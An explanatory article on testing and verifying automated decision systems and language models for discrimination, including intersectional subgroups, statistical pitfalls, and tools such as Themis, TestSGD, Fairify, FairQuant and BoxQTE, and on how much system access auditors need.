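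Testers try only a sample of inputs, so they can miss discrimination against a rare combination of groups. Suppose a lender records six protected attributes with 2, 5, 6, 2, 8 and 4 values, which make 3,840 combinations. Its program refuses applicants with one combination and approves everyone else. If sex is one of the two-valued attributes, changing it alters the decision only for the refused combination and its counterpart of the other sex. The causal discrimination score for sex is therefore 2/3,840, or about 0.05%, and 1,000 random paired tests on sex would miss the problem 59% of the time.

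### What a high combined score means

Galhotra and colleagues used Themis to test combinations of attributes on the decision tree whose designers had tried to remove gender discrimination.

| Attributes changed | Causal score |
|---|---|
| Gender | 11.2% |
| Marital status | 36.1% |
| Race | 36.6% |
| Gender and race | 52.5% |
| Gender, marital status and race | 77.2% |

They take the rise from 11.2% to 77.2% as a sign that the tree looks fair on gender overall but discriminates heavily on gender within particular groups, but the scores do not establish this. A causal score can never fall when a tester adds attributes, so the combined score must be at least 36.6%, the score for race alone. The separate scores for the three attributes add up to 83.9%, and the combined score would be that high if each attribute affected different applicants. The tree could therefore have reached 77.2% without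 treating any combination of attributes differently.

The result for gender and race is more suggestive. Their separate scores add up to only 47.8%, so at least 4.7% of applicants would get a different answer only if both attributes changed. However, the researchers allowed an error of five percentage points in this experiment, so even this 4.7% could be due to chance. A more direct test would calculate the score for gender separately within each race and marital status.

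A high combined score also doesn't measure how many people a system harms. The lender that refuses one combination in 3,840 has a causal score of 100% for all six attributes together, because any approved applicant would be refused if their attributes were changed to that combination.

### Counting the groups

The number of groups depends on what counts as a group. For the lender's six attributes:

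| Type of group | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| One value of one attribute | Women | 27 |
| One value of each of two attributes | Black women | 290 |
| One value of all six attributes | A full combination | 3,840 |
| One value of each of any number of attributes | Any of the above | 17,009 |
| Any set of values of any number of attributes | Black or Hispanic women | 67,232,024 |

The figure of 17,009 comes from giving each attribute one extra option, "any value". This makes 3 × 6 × 7 × 3 × 9 × 5 = 17,010 groups, including the whole population, which is then left out.

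Estimating the approval rate of each full combination to within five points at 99% confidence takes 664 applicants per combination, or about 2.5 million runs in total. A program that answers 1,000 queries a second would finish in 42 minutes, while a language model that takes a second per answer would need a month. The same runs cover all the broader groups, which are made up of full combinations. Testing only pairs of values takes about 32,000 runs, because each applicant belongs to 15 pairs.

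Invented applicants make this possible. Among 10,000 real applicants, a full combination would have an average of 2.6 members, and many would have none.

### False alarms

Suppose the lender's program treats all 3,840 combinations alike, and a tester compares each one's approval rate with the overall rate. At the usual 5% significance level, about 192 comparisons will raise a false alarm.

The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Each combination then has to meet a significance level of about 0.0013%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across the whole test to at most 5%.

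The correction reduces the test's *power*, its chance of detecting a real gap. If the program approves half of all applicants, 664 runs per combination give the test an 80% chance of detecting a combination whose approval rate is 5.4 percentage points lower. With the correction, that chance falls to about 6%. Restoring it to 80% takes nearly 3.5 times as many runs, or 8.8 million across all combinations.

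A tester who can generate new applicants can use fewer runs by retesting only the flagged combinations. Of the 192 false alarms, about ten would be flagged again in a second round at the 5% level, and on average about 0.5 would be flagged again in a third. A real gap of 5.4 points would be flagged in all three rounds about half the time, and the extra rounds would add only about 5% to the number of runs. Each round needs new applicants because reanalysing the old ones would reproduce the same chance differences.

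If a program always gives the same answer to the same input, a split pair needs no such correction, no matter how many other pairs the tester tried.

### Why finding the worst-treated group is hard

A computer can easily check 17,009 groups once it has the decisions, but the number of groups grows quickly with more characteristics. If each group is defined by the subset of characteristics its members have, 20 yes-or-no characteristics give about a million groups, and 40 give about a trillion. Kearns and colleagues asked whether an auditor could find the worst-treated group without checking them all.

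"Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering" measures unfairness to a group by multiplying the group's share of the population by the gap between its approval rate and the overall rate. The paper proves that finding a group with a high value is essentially equivalent to a known problem called *weak agnostic learning*. In this problem, a learner receives labelled examples and a permitted type of rule. If some rule of that type predicts the labels clearly better than a coin toss, the learner must find a rule that also beats a coin toss, though perhaps by less. The learning is "agnostic" because it doesn't assume that any rule fits the labels perfectly, and "weak" because a small advantage over chance is enough.

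In an audit, the examples are people described by their protected attributes, and the labels are the system's decisions. Suppose a program approves half of all applicants, but approves 80% of a group that makes up a fifth of the applicants. Predicting approval for the group's members and refusal for everyone else is right 62% of the time. Finding the group therefore gives the auditor a rule that predicts decisions better than guessing, and finding such a rule would reveal a group with an unusual approval rate.

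Under standard assumptions about computation, no method can solve this problem in a reasonable time for every possible population. This is true even if the rules only join yes-or-no characteristics with "and", as in "Black and female and disabled". The obstacle is computing time rather than data. With *d* characteristics, a sample size proportional to *d* is enough to estimate the approval rates of all 2<sup>*d*</sup> groups, but there may be too many groups to check.

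The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not rule out success on ordinary data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) likewise describes the problem as hard in the worst case but tractable with standard machine-learning methods. The theorem also assumes the auditor receives a random sample of decisions, whereas a black-box tester can choose the inputs.

### A practical auditor

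Kearns and colleagues use linear regression to look for unfairly treated groups. Applied to loans, their method works as follows.

1. Code each decision as 1 for approval or 0 for refusal, and subtract the overall approval rate.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the result from the protected attributes.
3. Treat everyone with a predicted value below zero as one candidate group, and everyone above zero as another.
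4. Calculate the size of each group and its actual gap in approvals.

Any gap the auditor finds exists in the data, but the auditor may miss a larger one. A plain linear regression would not detect the discrimination in the program that approves only Black men and white women, because neither race nor sex alone predicts its decisions. A term for the combination of race and sex would solve this, but someone has to think to add it.

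Kearns, Neel and colleagues tested their method further on four datasets in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018). They compared false positive rates, the share of people with a true negative label whom a model wrongly labels positive. Models trained to equalise these rates for each attribute separately still had substantial gaps for subgroups in three of the four datasets.

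The researchers also trained a model to reduce the gaps that the auditor found, and checked the result by brute force on 400 groups defined by two attributes. The largest unfairness value fell from 0.028 to less than 0.0028. For a group that makes up a tenth of the population, this is equivalent to a gap falling from 28 percentage points to less than 2.8. The check is good evidence that the auditor had not overlooked a large gap among those groups, but the researchers could not use brute force to check groups defined by all 18 protected attributes.

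### Choosing which groups to examine

FairVis, a tool by Cabrera and colleagues, lets users examine groups they suspect a model treats unfairly and также suggests others. The user loads a set of records with the model's predictions and the true outcomes, chooses groups and compares their error rates on a chart. To suggest more groups, FairVis clusters the records of similar people and describes each cluster by the attributes its members mostly share.

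The FairVis paper demonstrates the tool on COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants. A user who suspects racial bias finds a false positive rate of 43% for African-American men, compared with about 29% overall. FairVis then suggests a cluster of 249 people, mostly white women charged with felonies, with a false positive rate of 39%. The clusters use all the attributes, so they can reveal problems the user did not expect, but they don't correspond exactly to protected groups. FairVis also cannot generate new records when a group is small.

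TestSGD, a black-box tool presented by Zhang and Wang (2022) in *TESTSGD*, can test every combination of groups that makes up at least 5% of the training data. It defines each combination by a readable rule, such as "male, aged 40 or over, and Hispanic or of another race". It then slightly changes real records to generate at least 1,000 records of people who fit the rule and 1,000 of people who don't, and compares the model's predictions for the two sets.

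The number of groups ranged from 17 for a law-school dataset to 13,282 for data on crime in American communities, which took about eight hours to test. On COMPAS, the model predicted a high risk of reoffending for 20.7% of the older men in the example rule and 83.1% of everyone else. The tool's confidence level applies to each group separately, so the highest of 1,590 scores is probably a little too high, but chance cannot explain a gap of 62.4 points. The gap does not show that race, sex or age caused the difference, because the two sets of people may also differ in their criminal records.

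Some of the groups are odd. In a bank's marketing data, for example, the largest gap was between people aged 10 to 89 and those aged 90 or over. The 5% minimum applies to the group the rule describes but not to the comparison group, so a few customers aged 90 or over could produce the largest gap.

### Combinations in language models

Single-attribute tests can miss combined effects in language models too. *HInter* (2025) presents a tool to generate metamorphic tests for biases that appear only when two identity words change together. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026), which tested the explanations models write for Indian and American students, found that testing one attribute at a time substantially underestimated the disparities. Disability, for instance, mattered more when combined with other disadvantages.

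A larger disparity for a combination of groups may simply be the sum of separate disparities. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that rates women three points higher for anxiety and Muslims four points higher for depression. A Muslim woman who gets both increases is five points from the starting point (by Pythagoras' theorem), further than either increase alone would move her. Many audits would report this as an intersectional effect, although the model has only added two separate effects.

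Rahul and colleagues tested this common criterion on 150 artificial datasets that contained no combined effects. It wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 pairs of identities in each dataset. Their own method, which predicts each pair's result by adding the separate effects and flags only significant departures from that prediction, made an average of 0.09 mistakes per dataset. When the researchers added real combined effects, their method found 84% of them, compared with 32% for an improved version of the common criterion. Their method was less reliable on answers rounded to a questionnaire scale, where it raised at least one false alarm in 20% of datasets, but every published alternative they tried did so in at least 73%.

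They then had 13 open models answer questions about 10,000 invented Indian people. On average, their method flagged 3.0% of the pairs and the common criterion flagged 7.1%, but only about nine pairs per model were flagged by both. Combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation had the largest effects in every model. The direction of the effects changed with the wording of the prompt. The study measured the models' assumptions about people and did not test how the models make decisions.

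Separating penalties that add up from those specific to a combination of groups helps explain a disparity, but either kind can leave an applicant equally badly off. A tester who wants to know which combination is treated worst should compare their outcomes directly.

A result for one combination of groups in one setting may not hold in another. Yanaka, He and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Bias in Japanese Large Language Models from a Contextualized Perspective*, found that the same combination of attributes produced different biases in different contexts. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that outcomes could be uneven across combinations even when the measured disparity was low.

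### Which groups should count?

No imperfect system can be fair to every conceivable group because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, someone could always define a group as the people the system got wrong. Somebody therefore has to decide which attributes may define a group and how small a group may be.

The choice of attributes can have strange results. Kearns and colleagues cite a ProPublica investigation of Facebook's former hate speech rules, which protected a group only if every characteristic defining it was on a list. Race and sex were on the list but age was not, so the rules protected white men but not Black children.

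A minimum group size can hide discrimination just as easily. When Zhang and Wang set the minimum at 5% for the law-school data, TestSGD found a gap of 15 points for men who were Asian or Black. At 10%, the largest gap it found was one point. The measure used by Kearns and colleagues has no fixed minimum but gives small groups little weight. If a program refused everyone in a group making up 1% of applicants, its unfairness value for that group would be at most 0.01, the same as for a ten-point gap affecting a tenth of applicants.

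By default, a system's developers make these decisions because, as Chen and colleagues note, a test checks the fairness condition that the developers adopt. Zhang and Wang think lawmakers should probably set the minimum size. New York City's hiring rule sets it at 2% of the data, but the only combinations it covers are those of sex with race or ethnicity. An audit can therefore meet the rule without examining older women or disabled Black applicants as groups.

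## What does access to the inside of a system add?

Random tests can show that discriminatory inputs are rare, but not that there are none. *White-box* methods, which use a model's internals, such as its weights or decision trees, can sometimes prove that there are none or calculate exactly what share of inputs are discriminatory.

### Proving that no split pair exists

*Verification* turns the paired test into a mathematical problem. The tester writes out the model's calculation twice, once for an applicant and once for a counterpart with the same unprotected entries but a different protected attribute. A constraint solver then looks for entries that make the two decisions differ. Any it finds form a split pair. If it proves that none exist, the model would pass every possible paired test.

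*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) applied this to neural networks. Each neuron in these networks calculates a weighted sum, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero if it isn't. The solver may have to consider both cases for every neuron, so 50 neurons can produce 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion.

Fairify reduces the work by dividing the input space into parts, such as people aged 80 to 89 who work 51 to 60 hours a week. Within one part, many neurons always output zero. Fairify removes them without affecting the decision and gives the solver the smaller network. If the solver still has no answer after 100 seconds, Fairify also removes neurons that were almost always inactive in trial runs. A proof obtained this way holds only for the reduced network, which the developer can choose to use instead of the original.

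Biswas and Rajan tested 25 networks, none with more than 300 hidden neurons. The solver alone settled only one, even with 30 hours per network. Fairify settled 19 in 30 minutes each, every time by finding a split pair. It did not prove any whole network fair, but it proved that parts of the input space contained no split pairs. For one network trained on German credit data, this was true of 199 of the 201 parts, so a developer would know to look at the other two. Akash and colleagues object that such tools cannot distinguish between the split pairs they find, so developers cannot decide which to investigate first.

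Proofs of this kind miss the same things as paired tests. A model that decides by postcode and never reads race would pass verification.

### Calculating the share of discriminatory inputs

One split pair is enough to show that a model discriminates, but a developer may also want to know how often it does. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) explains its method with a small network that makes hiring decisions. The network's inputs are gender, an interview score from 1 to 5 and years of experience from 0 to 5, which gives 30 combinations of score and experience.

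FairQuant first calculates the range of outputs the network could produce for all the women, then for all the men. These ranges are too wide to settle anything, so it splits the applicants by interview score and recalculates. For scores of 4 and 5, the narrower ranges prove that men and women get the same decisions, which settles 12 of the 30 combinations. Another split settles the six combinations with a score of 3. FairQuant continues until it has settled every combination or reached a limit on the number of splits.

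FairQuant can calculate the exact share of inputs that are discriminatory for some networks but not for others. On seven networks trained on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, the largest with 10,000 neurons, it classified every input and found that between 1.8% and 2.7% were discriminatory. On a census network with only 128 neurons, it proved that 19% of inputs were not discriminatory and left the other 81% undecided, apart from 71,012 individual examples of discrimination. For that network, 1,000 random paired tests would be more informative, because they would estimate the share to within about three percentage points.

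Exact calculation is easier for a *tree ensemble*, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees. All applicants who follow the same path through every tree get the same output. The tests along those paths limit the range of each attribute, so these applicants make up a *box* in the input space, such as everyone under 50 with an income between $30,000 and $60,000.

*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* presents BoxQTE, a tool that uses these boxes to find all the discriminatory inputs.

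1. A solver looks for two boxes that receive opposite decisions and contain at least one pair of applicants who differ only in a protected attribute.
2. BoxQTE works out which applicants in the first box have such a counterpart in the second. All of them are discriminatory inputs.
3. It tells the solver to ignore that pair of boxes and find another.
4. When no pairs are left, it adds up the discriminatory inputs, counting each one once, and divides by the size of the input space.

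The lender's income threshold is $45,000 for white applicants and $50,000 for Black applicants. One box contains the approved white applicants, and another contains the refused Black applicants. The income ranges of the two boxes overlap between $45,000 and $50,000. If the form accepts incomes from zero to $100,000, exactly 5% of inputs are discriminatory.

If BoxQTE runs out of time, it reports a lower and an upper limit on the share. In the main experiments, it finished all ten combinations of dataset and protected attribute, the slowest in under four minutes.

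### BoxQTE against four black-box tools

The researchers also used BoxQTE to collect examples of discrimination, sampling up to a million inputs from the discriminatory regions it had found. Four black-box tools each searched the same models for an hour. Across the ten combinations, BoxQTE found on average 12.2 times as many discriminatory inputs as AFT, 63.0 times as many as ExpGA, 653.6 times as many as Themis and 1,714.2 times as many as SG, in 1.4% of the time. The table shows five of the ten combinations.

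| Dataset and protected attribute | Discriminatory share | BoxQTE | AFT | ExpGA | Themis | SG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, age | 0.04% | 999,987 | 66 | 1,930 | 12 | 29 |
| German credit, gender | 2.19% | 999,997 | 142,362 | 45,311 | 2,455 | 649 |
| US census, age | 0.36% | 1,000,000 | 94,328 | 6,801 | 91 | 309 |
| Bank marketing, age | 8.17% | 1,000,000 | 155,892 | 6,942 | 2,257 | 1,744 |
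| COMPAS, gender | 1.46% | 8,118 | 3,793 | 319 | 1,678 | 113 |

The gap is widest in the first row, where the best black-box tool, ExpGA, found 1,930 discriminatory inputs in an hour, while BoxQTE found 999,987 in 32 seconds.

These ratios depend heavily on the limit of a million examples, because BoxQTE can draw as many as the user wants once it has located them. With a limit of 100,000, it would have found about 1.3 times as many as AFT on average, not 12.2 times. On the COMPAS data, where the input space is small and BoxQTE found only 8,118 examples, AFT found nearly half as many.

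Slow software also explains some of the gap. If 0.04% of inputs are discriminatory and Themis found 12 in an hour, it probably tested about 30,000 applicants, or eight per second. A model of 50 small trees can process applicants much faster than that. At 1,000 applicants per second, random testing would have found about 1,400 discriminatory inputs in an hour.

The results for models with little or no discrimination are better evidence for the value of access. In three of the ten combinations, BoxQTE proved in less than a tenth of a second that there were no discriminatory inputs. The black-box tools searched these models for an hour and found nothing. But AFT and SG also found nothing in a law-school model in which 0.09% of inputs were discriminatory, so a tester using either tool could not have distinguished it from the fair models.

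All these models were small, with 50 trees and at most three splits per path. The counts are also a poor measure of harm, because a million examples may all come from one faulty rule, which might affect none of a bank's customers or a large share of them.

### Following gradients and paths

Other white-box methods use a model's internals to search for discrimination without trying to measure all of it. ADF, described in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, follows a neural network's gradient, which it calculates from the weights. It first changes an applicant's data repeatedly to move it closer to the network's decision boundary, where discriminatory inputs tend to lie. It then uses the gradient to search around the examples it has found.

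Access to the gradient doesn't guarantee a better search. In the one-hour test by Fan and colleagues, ExpGA found more than five times as many discriminatory inputs as ADF.

*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) presents PyFair, a tool that follows the paths inputs take through a network. PyFair joins two copies of the network, which receive the same unprotected attributes but different protected ones. The combined network outputs 1 if the copies' decisions differ. PyFair runs an example and records which neurons were active, then uses a solver to look for an input that would activate a different set. It repeats this until some input produces a 1.

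If PyFair explores every path without finding a 1, it has proved that the original network has no discriminatory inputs. But the number of paths usually grows too fast for it to finish, and if it runs out of time without finding a 1, the result is inconclusive. PyFair has been more useful for finding discrimination than for proving its absence. It found split pairs in some networks where Fairify had reported none, and in networks that developers had already retrained to reduce bias.

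### Finding the cause

A developer who has thousands of split pairs still needs to know what they have in common, but may not need access to the model's internals to find out. Remi, the tool in *Fairness Invariants*, uses only pairs of inputs and their outputs. It labels each pair as matching or split, then trains a decision tree to predict the label. The tree's branches give readable rules for where the system discriminates.

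In one example, a hiring program considers only an applicant's years of experience and college rank (a lower number is better). Ethnicity affects which colleges people attend, so Remi changes the college rank along with the ethnicity. Of 30,000 invented applicants, 2,250 would get a different decision after these changes. Remi produced 97 rules that covered 98% of them. One rule describes applicants with 12 to 15 years of experience whose college rank is between about 15 and 17 but would be between 18 and 23 if they belonged to the other ethnic group.

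The rules can also act as *guardrails*. When a new applicant matches a rule, the system can refer the case to a person instead of deciding automatically. Guardrails reduced discriminatory decisions from 2,250 to two in the hiring example, and by 40% to 70% in neural networks. However, guardrails don't fix the model, and the people who review the cases may also discriminate.

FairLint-DL (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) looks for the cause of discrimination inside a neural network. It is a code editor extension that lets developers check a dataset before they train a model on it. It trains its own network on the data, forces individual neurons on or off, and measures how much each one affects a discrimination score. On census data, it traced the largest effects to three neurons in the second layer. These neurons belong to FairLint-DL's own network, so the model the developer later trains may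 behave differently.

The tool's main score is also misleading. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari report that 96% of the people they examined in the census data exceeded the threshold for discrimination, which is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. To calculate the score, FairLint-DL averages the network's predictions for versions of a person with different protected attributes, then measures how uncertain that average is. If a network gave someone a 30% chance of a high income whatever their race, sex or age, the score would still be 0.88, so a high score can reflect ordinary uncertainty rather than discrimination. Another of their results is stronger evidence of discrimination. On average, a person's lowest predicted chance of a high income across the versions was only 58% of the highest.

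### How far do proofs scale?

The size of the input space can matter as much as the size of the model. FairQuant handled 10,000 neurons when the data had six attributes, but left most inputs undecided for some much smaller networks when the data had 13 attributes. For tree ensembles, the number of boxes typically grows exponentially with the number of trees. The 50 trees in the BoxQTE experiments could have up to 8⁵⁰ combinations of paths, although most combinations include paths that contradict each other, so no applicant can fit them.

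Work from 2026 has not removed these limits. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 10 to 100 trees. Its tool, XCount, estimates how many regions are affected by a change in a chosen attribute. Some regions are much larger than others, so this count does not give the share of inputs affected. With 30 minutes for each case, XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 cases. It solved fewer than half of the cases in which the trees contained more than 400 different conditions.

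*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) reports fairness proofs for two census-data networks with 24 and 50 hidden neurons. When only the protected attribute could change, the tool proved fairness for 87% to 89% of the people tested, in less than a second each. When other attributes could also vary slightly, the share fell to as little as 22%, and the average time per person on the larger network rose to as much as 99 seconds.

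There appears to be no published proof that a large language model treats people alike whatever their race or sex. The tool by Tumlin and colleagues does not yet handle models that generate text one token at a time, or attention, the mechanism that most language models use to relate words to one another. Such a proof would also need an exact definition of which texts differ only in race, which is much harder to write for a letter than for a form.

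Some methods offer weaker guarantees. *COFT* (2026) describes a text-generation method that compares each prompt with a copy that hides the protected attribute, and adjusts the choice of each token to reduce the difference. The method provides a statistical guarantee for each step, but only for text generated this way. The paper warns users not to mistake this for total immunity from bias.

### How much access should auditors have?

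*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than submit inputs and read outputs. The results for small models support this. Without access to the inside of a system, an auditor cannot prove that discrimination is absent, and may not be able to distinguish a fair model from one that rarely discriminates.

Access to training data makes it possible to examine how biased labels could have affected one person's prediction. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) presents a method that does this by changing a few training labels. It could help someone who was refused a loan find out whether past discrimination contributed to the decision, which a paired test cannot do.

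The case for testing from outside is also strong. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum that an informative audit needs. The same test works on any type of model, and an auditor can easily repeat it. The paper's claim is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, because black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient.

Outside testing also gives auditors more independence. A journalist with an ordinary account can test a product without the company's permission, but a company that opens its model to an auditor can choose the auditor and set conditions. Outside tests are usually cheaper too, since they don't require specialists to analyse the model or a secure place to examine it.

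The most important advantage of an outside test is that it can cover the whole product. A proof about a neural network doesn't cover the rules that a lender applies to the network's output. Even if a proof correctly shows that the network has no discriminatory inputs, the lender can still discriminate by requiring a higher score from Black applicants. Paired tests of the lender's application form could reveal this.

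Companies may be able to prove some claims about a model to an auditor while keeping its weights secret. *Certified but Private* (2026) discusses *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. It cites two systems, FairProof and FairZK, that apply them to fairness. These proofs do not by themselves cover the parts of the product outside the model.

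### Is the tested system the one in use?

The system tested in a black-box audit may behave differently from the one in use, so *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* goes too far in describing audit results as guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. Testing the live product through an ordinary account reduces this risk more than testing a copy supplied by the company.

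With good records, an auditor could see which real decisions came from the version that was tested. The company could calculate a digital fingerprint of the model, its instructions and its cutoffs at the time of the audit, then store the current fingerprint with every real decision. Any change to these parts would change the fingerprint.

The company could also keep the inputs and outputs of real decisions and let the auditor run a random sample of the inputs through the tested system. If the system always gives the same answer to the same input, and its answers match the recorded decisions in all 300 sampled cases, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that its answers would differ from the recorded decisions in less than about 1% of all recorded cases. For a language model whose answers vary, the auditor would have to compare approval rates over repeated runs.

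Both checks depend on complete and accurate records. Records would be harder to alter or omit later if an independent body held a copy, or if applicants received a receipt with the fingerprint and the time of the decision. Real applications contain personal information, so the auditor would need secure access to them.
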